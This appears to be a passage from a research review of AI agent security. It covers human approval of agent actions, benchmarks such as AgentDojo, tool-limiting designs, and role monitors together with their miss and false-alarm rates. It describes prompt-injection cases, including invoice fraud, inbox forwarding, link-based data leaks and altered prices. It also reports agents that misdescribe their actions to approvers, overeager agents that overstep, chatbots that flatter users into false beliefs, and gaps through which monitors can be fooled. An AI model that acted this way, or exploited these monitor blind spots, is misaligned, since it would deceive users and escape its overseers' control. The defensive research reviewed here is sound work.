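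Anthropic also used a model to re-grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting records from a live database. The share was 2.4% in flagged sessions that used the automated check instead. Because these figures cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how often ordinary sessions lead to serious harm. Users also chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task, so differences between tasks may explain some of the gap.

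### Less supervision, or a different kind

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. On its own, this increase looks like the decline in checking that the simple model of a user predicts.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, but not necessarily less. They let the agent work without approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

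The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, read the same numbers less favourably, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the rate almost doubled but rose by only four percentage points. Part of the rise comes from the change in approvals, because someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing and has less need to interrupt it.

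The comparison may partly reflect differences between users. The approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using Claude Code very heavily. These users might have given it more freedom from the start.

Two other results support Anthropic's interpretation. Among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It is sensible to give more freedom to an agent that has become more reliable. The later experiment also suggests that people refuse only 5% to 17% of dangerous commands when asked to approve them. If so, people who turn off approval requests lose little protection.

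The interpretation fits mistakes better than attacks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The other leading reasons were that they had enough help to continue on their own, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Users were evidently watching the quality of the work, but in Ryu and colleagues' study, doing so seemed to give little protection against planted flaws.

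An interruption also has to come in time. It can save a half-finished program, but it can't recall a file the agent has already sent to a stranger. And it doesn't help against a false statement that looks like a normal answer, as in the invoice fraud.

Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions agents took through its service for outside developers had a person involved in some way, and that 0.8% were irreversible. A model produced these estimates from individual actions. They are reassuring about accidents, but they don't measure whether the person involved was paying attention.

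### Conversations in which judgment may be distorted

The largest record of what people come to believe when they use AI is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. The study looked for conversations that could give someone a false picture of reality, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their own values. No attacker was involved, and the researchers excluded users who showed malicious intent.

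Sharma and colleagues used one model to discard conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model to grade the rest. The most severe grade for distorted reality covered cases such as a chatbot confirming a delusion or supplying invented information. This was the most common severe problem, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

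The researchers looked separately for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, they found signs that someone had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message drafted by the chatbot and regretting it. The search for these signs covered moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 doesn't give the share of severe cases that ended in real distortion.

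Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as lower limits, because a person who acts on bad advice may never return to say so. But grading errors could also make the rates too high. If the model wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would make up 0.05% of all conversations, or about two-thirds of those counted as severe. The model's grades fell within one level of human grades more than 95% of the time, which is good agreement overall but leaves room for error in a category this rare.

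About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Chatbots usually distorted a user's picture of reality by enthusiastically agreeing with what the user already believed, and less often by inventing facts. In most of these cases, the user actively sought agreement and built on it.

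This differs from the central T15 cases, where an attacker gives the user a new false belief. An analysis of this kind would probably miss the invoice fraud, because the conversation is short, polite and apparently accurate. The low rate for technical work is therefore weak evidence that companies are safe from attack. The study does suggest that vulnerable users would be more receptive to an attacker. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis, and distortion was more common when users were vulnerable.

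User satisfaction is also a poor way to detect manipulation. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Session ratings in HAT-Lab showed a similar pattern. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulated replies would hear from few of the people affected.

### Why incident lists cannot give rates

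The conversation study can report a rate because the researchers know how many conversations they examined, but lists of incidents have no such total. The most prominent recent example is the collection behind the 2026 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a companion to its list for agents. OWASP (2026) says the edition draws on thousands of real-world incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the collection holds 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote of security practitioners counted for three-quarters of the final ranking, and the incidents counted for a quarter.

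Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the vote, but by incident count it would have missed the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

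That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried, or if they succeeded and nobody noticed. The last possibility deserves particular weight because few people in HAT-Lab recognised the attacks. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many attacks companies faced and how many they stopped, which a list of published incidents doesn't show.

Incident counts can mislead when victims recognise and report some harms more often than others. Suppose that planted advice harms 10,000 people in a year, and one in a hundred recognises what happened and reports it. Suppose also that agents accidentally delete files at 200 companies, and nine in ten of those companies report it. An incident list would then have 100 entries for planted advice and 180 for deleted files, although planted advice harmed 50 times as many victims. Wrong answers are often easier to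 recognise than attacks, which may help explain why misinformation, a category that includes honest errors, ranked near the top of OWASP's incidents but near the bottom of the vote.

Incident totals also depend on what a source counts as one incident. A vulnerability database has one entry per flaw, whether attackers used the flaw against a million people or never used it at all.

Other collections are broader still. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset that draws partly on OWASP's material, includes real attacks, disclosed flaws, laboratory demonstrations and the findings of hired or volunteer attackers. It also has an entry for each probe in certain security-testing tools. The entries are labelled by category, so readers can separate them, but the total doesn't measure how often real incidents occurred. Enkrypt AI keeps realised harm apart from demonstrations in its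 *Agent Incident Registry*, arguing that "once mixed the counts mean nothing".

Some entries concern a different problem. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* covers a separate OWASP report on incidents. One of its main cases is a breach of Mexican government agencies, in which attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help break in and exposed about 150 gigabytes of data. The AI systems were the attackers' tools, and nobody in the case was deceived by an agent they trusted.

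The AI Incident Database relies on voluntary reports from experts and members of the public. MIT, which runs a tracker based on the database, warns that this leaves the data open to sampling bias. Details can also change as a case passes from one list to another. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) attributes the planted recommendations to "over 50 companies". Microsoft had found about 50 prompts from 31 companies, so the summary overstates the number of companies by at least 60%.

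A company could estimate what share of its employees' assistants hold a planted preference. Microsoft has published a search that finds employees who clicked links of this kind. The company could check the memories stored by those employees' assistants, along with those of a random sample of their colleagues. It could then compare the suppliers that the two groups later chose, as a first step towards measuring the harm.

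## Tests of limiting an agent's tools, links and permissions

A company can limit a compromised agent's actions without knowing how often attackers will strike or how to recognise them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company caps refunds rather than relying on the worker to catch every lie. A login alone is too loose a limit because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish what it may do there.

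### Restricting tools and separating models

The simplest limit is to give the agent only the tools that the task needs. An agent that summarises a mailbox needs to read email but not send it. Without a sending tool, it can't forward the mailbox to a stranger, even if an attacker plants an instruction to do so. If the agent chooses its own tools, it has to do so before it reads anything an outsider could have written, or the attacker can influence the choice.

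Some systems also restrict a tool's arguments, the details an agent fills in when it uses the tool, such as the recipient of a message. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that also allow reading email and posting to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt and the agent finishes the summary.

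The attacker might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses software with no language model in it to compare each new set of rules with the old one. New rules take effect automatically only if they allow no tool use that the old rules didn't; otherwise, they need approval.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a planning model that never receives what the tools return, and a separate "quarantined" model that reads the untrusted material but makes no decisions. A planted instruction therefore can't add a step to the plan.

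An attacker can still corrupt the data that the plan uses. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the planner writes three steps: open the bill, extract the account number and amount, and pay. If the bill contains an attacker's account number, the agent can follow the plan exactly and pay the attacker. To defend against this, CaMeL also tracks where data came from and checks each tool use against that origin. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which either permits email or doesn't, and so can't stop a permitted email from carrying stolen data. But a rule against paying account numbers found in untrusted files would also block legitimate bills.

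### AgentDojo

Researchers mostly compare these designs on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces for testing prompt injection. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, in four settings: office work, Slack, travel and banking. Pairing each task with each attacker's goal in the same setting gave 629 attack cases. The main measures are the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

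The benchmark uses ordinary code to decide whether an attack succeeded, for example by checking whether money has moved. A language model used as a judge could be misled by the same planted text as the agent. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

In the original tests, having GPT-4o pick its tools in advance cut attack success to 7.5%. Without a defence, a similar attack on the same model worked nearly half the time. Many tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something, so the tools for each were easy to separate. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues add that in a long-running conversation, an attacker could tell the agent to wait until a later task gave it the tool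 the attack needed.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Shi and colleagues found that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the share of tasks completed. They imitated a careless user by automatically approving every proposed expansion of the rules. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so a careful user would have had few to review. When a security-conscious person reviewed the expansions, no attack succeeded.

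Other teams have since tested the same systems and found greater drawbacks. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) tested CaMeL and Progent alongside their own system, which keeps sensitive data from the model and lets only a separate program carry out actions. That program accepts an approval only for the exact request the policy checked, so changing the recipient afterwards invalidates the approval.

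| Results on AgentDojo from Ma and Schmid | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.5% | 70.1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Two other groups found similar results. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, completed 31.0% of tasks and took about six times as long as Progent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL running on GPT-5.2 stopped every attack in the banking setting and completed 37.5% of the tasks, about half as many as with its policy checks off. All three groups were promoting rival systems and may not have set CaMeL up as well as its designers would. Still, they got similar results with different models, and the drop in completed tasks with the checks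 on suggests that the checks cause much of the loss.

Planning everything in advance is also harder outside simple benchmarks. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL operated a computer through its screen. Its plans needed about 41 tool uses on average, compared with five in AgentDojo, because the planner had to allow for many things that might appear. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores everything outsiders write will fail some of its tasks.

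Newer designs try to recover the lost usefulness. When SecureClaw blocks an action, it suggests a safe alternative, such as saving a draft for the user to approve. In a sample of 50 cases from another benchmark, these suggestions raised the share of tasks completed from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Randori, the system in *The LLMbda Calculus*, resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs and completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on. This is the best combination of security and usefulness among these results, but the test used only 16 different user tasks.

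*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports no successful attacks, even when attackers adapted to the defence over repeated attempts. But the researchers gave the system an ideal policy for every task, and writing such policies is a large part of the problem. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete rules, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them.

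A low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that a new defence works. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that fixed attacks like those in AgentDojo succeed less than 10% of the time against the recent model DeepSeek-v4-Pro even with no defence, which may make strict limits look unnecessary. But after the researchers added a filter that had stopped every fixed attack, newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

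AutoDojo also found that attacks succeed more often when users leave more to the agent. For example, "deal with my invoices" leaves more for the agent to decide than "Pay Acme £4,200 to the account on file". In the banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, the attack success rate was 66.7% for requests that left the choice of action open and 13.9% for fully specified ones. Each group contained only a few tasks, but the pattern mostly held in the other settings.

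### Links and images

An agent can leak data just by opening a web address, because the address can contain information and the site's owner can read all of it in the site's logs. An attacker who gets an agent to open an address containing private data, or to display an image from one, can collect that data without the user noticing. OpenAI gives a harmless example on a help page, where a link to a car-search service also reveals that the user lives in London.

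OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. A trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, and a short list produces so many false alarms that people learn to click through them. ChatGPT instead checks whether a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found the exact address on the public web. If it has, the agent may open the address automatically; otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. A related check looks for information from the conversation in anything the agent is about to send. If it finds any, ChatGPT either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

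The reasoning is sound, because an address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. OpenAI's two posts don't report how many leaks the checks stop or how often they interrupt harmless browsing. They do show that the threat is real, since outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT in 2025 that worked half the time in testing with one particular request.

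This check protects the user's data but doesn't establish that the page is safe. A phishing site that the crawler has already visited could pass, and OpenAI warns that an approved page may still be deceptive. Following OWASP's advice to limit an agent's ability to print links helps more against the fake security update, but it also makes the agent worse at citing its sources.

### The Rule of Two

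Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simple test for deciding which limits to apply. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

- A: it processes material from untrusted sources.
- B: it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change things or communicate with outsiders.

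An email assistant that accepts mail from anyone, has access to private data and can send messages freely could read a hostile message, collect private emails and send them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by accepting email only from trusted senders, by denying the assistant access to private data, or by requiring that a person check each draft unless the recipient is trusted. An agent may also switch between different combinations of these abilities during a session. For example, it could research something on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

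Meta argues for the rule with hypothetical examples and gives no test results. In AgentDojo, tool selection stopped most attacks by taking away an agent's ability to send or change things, which supports part of the rule. None of these studies compared agents that follow the rule with agents that break it. Meta also says the rule doesn't prevent some harms, including misinformation in an agent's reply.

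### What a confirmation should show

Many agents need all three properties to be useful, so developers often rely on a person to confirm each payment or message. That person can judge the request only by what the screen shows. If the agent writes the description, an attacker who controls the agent also controls what the person reads. The system that will carry out the action should therefore write the description, showing the exact recipient, amount and contents it has received.

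For remote payments, European rules already require that the payer see the amount and the payee, and that the approval become invalid if either changes. AI agents often lack this protection. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products tie an approval to the type of tool rather than the exact command. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten systems for running agents. In four of the eight where they could measure it, the action could change after it was approved.

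The researchers also tested how much the source of the description matters. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent added a hidden copy to an outsider. The researchers showed the agent's request to send the email to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, and all refused it when they saw a card built from the actual request. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% from the agent's description and 98% from the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would have been 2%.

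In another test, Kodathala and colleagues used simple programs as stand-ins for human approvers on AgentDojo cases in which the agent lied about its action. The card cut attack success from 54% to 3% when the program compared the displayed action with the user's task. When the program instead believed any explanation it was shown from the agent, the card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation, which cut attack success to 5%.

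The tests involved no people, so they show which information an approver needs but not how many people would use it. Claude Code users approve nearly every request they see, and an accurate card can't help someone who doesn't read it. Showing the card on a separate phone added no measurable protection in these tests, although it should help if an attacker controls the computer's screen.

Even a careful user can miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, a user might forbid the agent to send salary data outside the company. The agent copies the salaries into a report and later emails the report to a client. Each action is allowed on its own, but together they break the user's rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a confirmation prompt that shows what the next action would complete, given what the agent has already done.

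### The clerk who can still pay

These limits can do much to prevent the invoice fraud if the agent makes the payment. A rule can restrict payments to accounts on the approved vendor list, and a system like SecureClaw can stop the agent from changing the recipient after approval. Similar limits can keep a planted instruction from making the agent send the company's invoices to an outsider.

A confirmation screen adds little once the copilot has deceived the clerk, because the account number on the screen will match the one the copilot gave. The screen needs to show something the clerk doesn't already believe, such as a notice that this account isn't the one on file for the supplier. Kodathala and colleagues' system requests approval when a recipient is new, which would help here, though a genuine new supplier would trigger the same request.

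In OWASP's version of the fraud, the copilot reads email (A) and company records (B) and answers a question, but doesn't pay anyone. A copilot that can't pay or send messages (C) satisfies the Rule of Two, but the clerk can pay, and does so on the copilot's advice. Tool limits don't restrict the person the agent has persuaded. The designers of these systems acknowledge this gap. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't cover attacks on an agent's text replies, and Debenedetti and colleagues warn that separating the planner from untrusted text won't help when an attacker only wants to alter an answer, such as a hotel recommendation.

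AgentDojo scores are therefore weak evidence about this kind of fraud. Most of its attacks count as successful only if the agent takes an action, and Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that steered the agent towards a different hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls the hotel's listing could change the information in it, and that even a person couldn't tell. That is fair for a hotel listing, but a company usually has an independent record of its suppliers' bank details.

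The payee check suggested earlier closes the gap because it doesn't use the copilot's answer. If the account number doesn't match the vendor list, the payment software holds the payment until someone calls the supplier on a number already on file. In the earlier invented example, one planted email in twenty led to a loss. A check that caught 95% of wrong account numbers would reduce that to one in 400.

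The check works only if the vendor list is reliable. The agent must not be able to edit the list, and any change of bank details needs the same phone call, or the attacker can ask for an update. For a new supplier, the company needs contact details from somewhere other than the invoice. OWASP recommends a second check on AI-generated information before critical decisions, but lists it under false information that spreads between systems, not under human manipulation.

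A company could also stop the copilot from writing account numbers itself. SecureClaw already replaces account numbers with codes before the model sees them. If ordinary software then filled in the real number, using only the vendor list, a hostile email could no longer supply the number in the copilot's answer. The clerk would still need the payee check for any number that arrived another way, such as in a forged invoice they opened themselves.

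## Tests of monitoring whether an agent keeps to its role

A company travel assistant finds flights and hotels, and books them when an employee asks. While looking for a flight, a compromised assistant might start opening payroll files. A tool limit won't stop it if someone once gave it access to the whole staff drive. But a monitor that compares the agent's actions with its role and the user's request has a good chance of catching the problem, because payroll files have nothing to do with the flight.

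To check whether an agent keeps to its role, a monitor needs a written role specific enough to settle awkward cases, such as whether a travel-booking assistant may look up an employee's travel allowance in the system that also holds salaries. It needs the user's request too, because the role alone would permit booking a flight to anywhere. It also needs a record of the agent's steps, since a step can look innocent on its own. OWASP warns that an agent can chain permitted tools in unexpected ways, for example by fetching sensitive data and then putting it in a reply. Finally, the monitor needs a test for departures from the role and a response to them, such as blocking the action or asking a person.

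Developers build the test in three main ways. They write fixed rules about what the agent may not do, compare its actions with its normal behaviour, or have a second model judge whether each step serves the request.

### A second model as judge

LlamaFirewall, a free set of security checks that Meta released in April 2025, includes a judge of this kind called AlignmentCheck. As the agent works, a language model compares the agent's reasoning, tool use and output with the user's stated goal. In an example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, a travel-planning agent reads a review site where an attacker has planted an instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside server. AlignmentCheck should stop the agent when the agent switches from planning the trip to summarising the chat, before the agent sends anything.

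On a private set of test cases, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. LlamaFirewall as a whole cut attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.7%. That result also reflects a separate filter for hostile text, so it doesn't show how much AlignmentCheck contributed. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck as "still experimental", although Meta uses the overall system in its own products.

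*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system built on the same idea. A model extracts every instruction from a conversation, including text that tools return, and scores how far each one contributes to what the user asked for, regardless of whether it is harmful. If an instruction contributes nothing, Task Shield warns the agent, reminds it of the user's goals and blocks any tool use that doesn't serve them. For example, a user might ask how to prepare the carbonara on a menu, while a planted note in the footer asks for recipes and costs for every dish. The note looks harmless, but the user didn't ask for that.

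On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent also completed more of its users' tasks under attack (69.8%, up from 50.1%), presumably because planted instructions distracted it less often. With no attack, it completed 73.2% of tasks with the shield and 69.1% without. The difference is four tasks out of 97, each attempted once, so it may be due to chance. Jia and colleagues tested only one company's models. Every check also requires extra model calls.

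The approach is weaker when users delegate broadly. If someone asks an agent to complete a to-do list, Task Shield rightly treats its items as part of the request. An attacker who can add an item to the list can therefore give the agent an instruction that appears to serve the user.

### Fixed rules

Rules cost almost nothing to run, but general-purpose ones can perform very badly. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compared several monitors on records of coding agents' runs. Models generated these records from 127 incident patterns, and human reviewers checked the step at which each harmful run strayed from its task. The main test used 108 harmful runs and 108 matched harmless ones.

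| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Share of caught runs flagged within three steps of the departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| 23 categories of behavioural limits | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% |
| Second model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |
| Text patterns, with the model for uncertain steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |

The text patterns flagged harmless runs nearly as often as harmful ones. They also tended to flag runs too early, on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong, so many of the runs counted as caught were false alarms that happened to come before a real problem. Using the patterns as a first filter worsened the second model's results, because the patterns settled many cases before the model could examine them.

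Some fixed rules may still be useful despite these results. The patterns had to cover all kinds of coding work, whereas a rule that bars a travel assistant from opening the payroll folder is easy to write and would rarely block anything legitimate. It is harder to anticipate what to forbid, and the 23 categories of limits caught none of the runs in which an agent gave itself extra permissions.

Even the second model's false alarm rate of 5.6% could be a heavy burden on reviewers. If 8.1% of runs go wrong, as in the researchers' larger dataset, about 60% of its alarms are real. If one run in 1,000 goes wrong, it produces about 59 false alarms for every real one. Reviewing that many alarms could cause the same fatigue seen with Claude Code's permission requests.

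### Comparison with normal behaviour

*Agent-Sentry* learns what is allowed from records of earlier runs instead of from hand-written rules. It tracks where the agent got each detail used in an action. In one test case, a user asks an agent to delete a calendar event, and planted text tells the agent to email a woman called Lily. Other users legitimately ask the agent to email Lily, so a list of approved recipients would let the message through. Agent-Sentry flags the email as doubtful because her address came from material that outsiders can write. It then passes the email to a judging model, which finds that the user didn't ask to email anyone.

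On a large set of runs that the researchers built, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and let 96.4% of harmless runs proceed. For the travel agent, the figures were 99.4% and 97.5%. The researchers kept the training runs separate from the test runs, but both came from the same collection. On runs from the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks, the same trained system blocked 90.9% of attacks but let only 64.4% of harmless runs proceed. For the travel agent, the figures fell to 85.7% and 83.3%. The abstract gives higher figures for these benchmarks (94.3% and 95.1%), but they come from a version that the researchers fitted and tested on the same runs.

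Two differences explain much of the drop. The new runs contained legitimate sequences of actions that were new to the system, and their users often left important details to be filled in from outside material, which resembles an attack. A company that monitors one agent should get results closer to the first set as long as the agent's work stays the same.

Agent-Sentry is fast. Its basic checks take less than a hundredth of a second per run, and it sends only about 3% of its decisions to the judging model, which takes 1.2 seconds for each. Its main weakness is that it relies on the agent to report where each detail came from. It cross-checks some of these reports against the original text, but a hijacked agent could still mislead it.

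### Monitors in live use

In Claude Code, an automated check by a second model replaces most permission requests. This monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's commentary or tool outputs. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and planted text can't reach the monitor directly. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders it.

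Anthropic tested the monitor in March 2026 on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two stages together would have blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Those cases also involved overeager agents rather than attackers.

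In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The monitor's accuracy depends partly on how precisely people state what they want.

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in all, a person makes the decisions again. This makes false alarms tolerable, but they still add up. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one. The payroll company Gusto reports at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful, but most of those blocks could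 equally be false alarms.

Later tests suggest the monitor has improved. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic then gave the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The average miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had studied some of these attacks, but in a set it never saw, the monitor also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed.

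Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with the monitor and its companion scanner for hostile text switched on, but only 0.09% succeeded with both switched off, so there was almost nothing for them to stop. The results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are more informative about what monitoring can add. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time when Codex had full access to the computer and 5.8% of the time in its Auto-review mode. Part of that drop may come from the restricted environment in which Codex runs in that mode, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

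*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides whether Codex may take an action outside its restricted environment. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it examines. As with human approvals, a high approval rate doesn't show whether the reviewer approved the right actions.

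There is less evidence on whether monitoring helps people finish more work. Among business customers that adopted Claude Code's automatic mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more code changes. But they may have been more productive anyway, and any gain could come from fewer interruptions rather than better monitoring.

Both products also leave some actions unchecked. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the reviewer evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary, and Claude Code lets its agent read files without consulting the monitor. With similar settings, the travel assistant could open the payroll files unchecked, and the monitor would step in only when the assistant tried to send them somewhere. Leaving reads unchecked is reasonable for a coding agent, which spends much of its time reading files. But the travel assistant already departs from its role when it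 reads the payroll files, so its monitor has to check reads too.

### A wrong answer within the role

Suppose instead that an employee asks the travel assistant for the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon. The cheapest ticket costs €120, but an attacker has altered the price data to list it at €210. The assistant recommends a €160 ticket, and the employee overpays by €40.

A fixed rule won't flag this case, because the assistant used only its flight search. It behaved as it does on any other day and took its prices from the usual source. A second model that checks whether the recommendation serves the request will find that it does. Better detection of departures from its role wouldn't help, because the assistant did exactly what the role requires, but with false information.

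These systems' designs reflect this limit. Jia and colleagues treat facts that a tool returns, such as a dentist's contact details, as support for the user's task rather than as instructions to check. *Agent-Sentry* explicitly excludes attacks that change only the agent's reply, such as a false summary of an email. Meta lists misleading tool output among the things *AlignmentCheck* helps detect, but the monitor looks for a change of goal, and a false price does not change the goal.

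Some monitors can't examine the false information. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that can veto the actions of Google's browsing agent. It receives only a description of each proposed action, without the unfiltered web page, so hostile text on the page can't influence it directly, but it also can't tell whether the page shows the right price. Anthropic accepts a similar trade-off in its monitor for Claude Code. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up.

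Role monitoring is therefore much better suited to detecting covert actions than false content. A covert action leaves a step in the record that the request doesn't explain, whereas a false statement can come from an ordinary series of steps. None of the detection rates above measures how often a monitor would catch the Lisbon answer.

### Checking claims against their sources

A monitor could check what the agent says as well as what it does, most simply by comparing the agent's answer with the data it received. This would probably have worked in HAT-Lab's travel task, where the agent added $10 to a competitor's fare, because the original fare would have contradicted the answer. It fails in the Lisbon case, where the assistant accurately reported altered data. There, the monitor would need another source that the attacker doesn't control, such as the airline's own booking system.

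The monitor would also have to check the tickets that the assistant rejected, because the false price belongs to one of them. The recommended ticket really does cost €160, so confirming only its price would make the bad advice look more trustworthy. If the attacker had removed the €120 flight from the data, the monitor would have to repeat the search elsewhere to find it, and the company would be paying for the assistant's work twice. Fares also change quickly, so legitimate differences between two sources would cause false alarms.

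Giving the monitor more to read can also make it less accurate. Anthropic's monitor became worse at recognising overeager actions when it was shown the agent's messages and the tools' results. Attackers could also plant text in the sources to mislead the monitor. Ordinary software that compares two numbers avoids both problems, but it can't judge whether a hotel is "charming" or a supplier is reliable.

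Checking claims is most practical when the answer is a single value that the company has in a trusted record, such as a supplier's bank details. A company can also specify in the agent's role which source it may use, but this works only if the monitor checks the agent's answers as well as its actions. Such a rule would stop the travel assistant from quoting a price from an unknown website, but not from repeating a false price in the airline data it is supposed to use.

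## Tests of moderation models that screen an agent's replies

A moderation model checks what an agent says against a policy, often before the user sees it, whereas role monitoring looks mainly at what the agent does. Developers built most moderation models to catch text that almost anyone would recognise as harmful, such as threats or instructions for making weapons, but a manipulated reply may contain nothing of that kind.

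### From reply to decision

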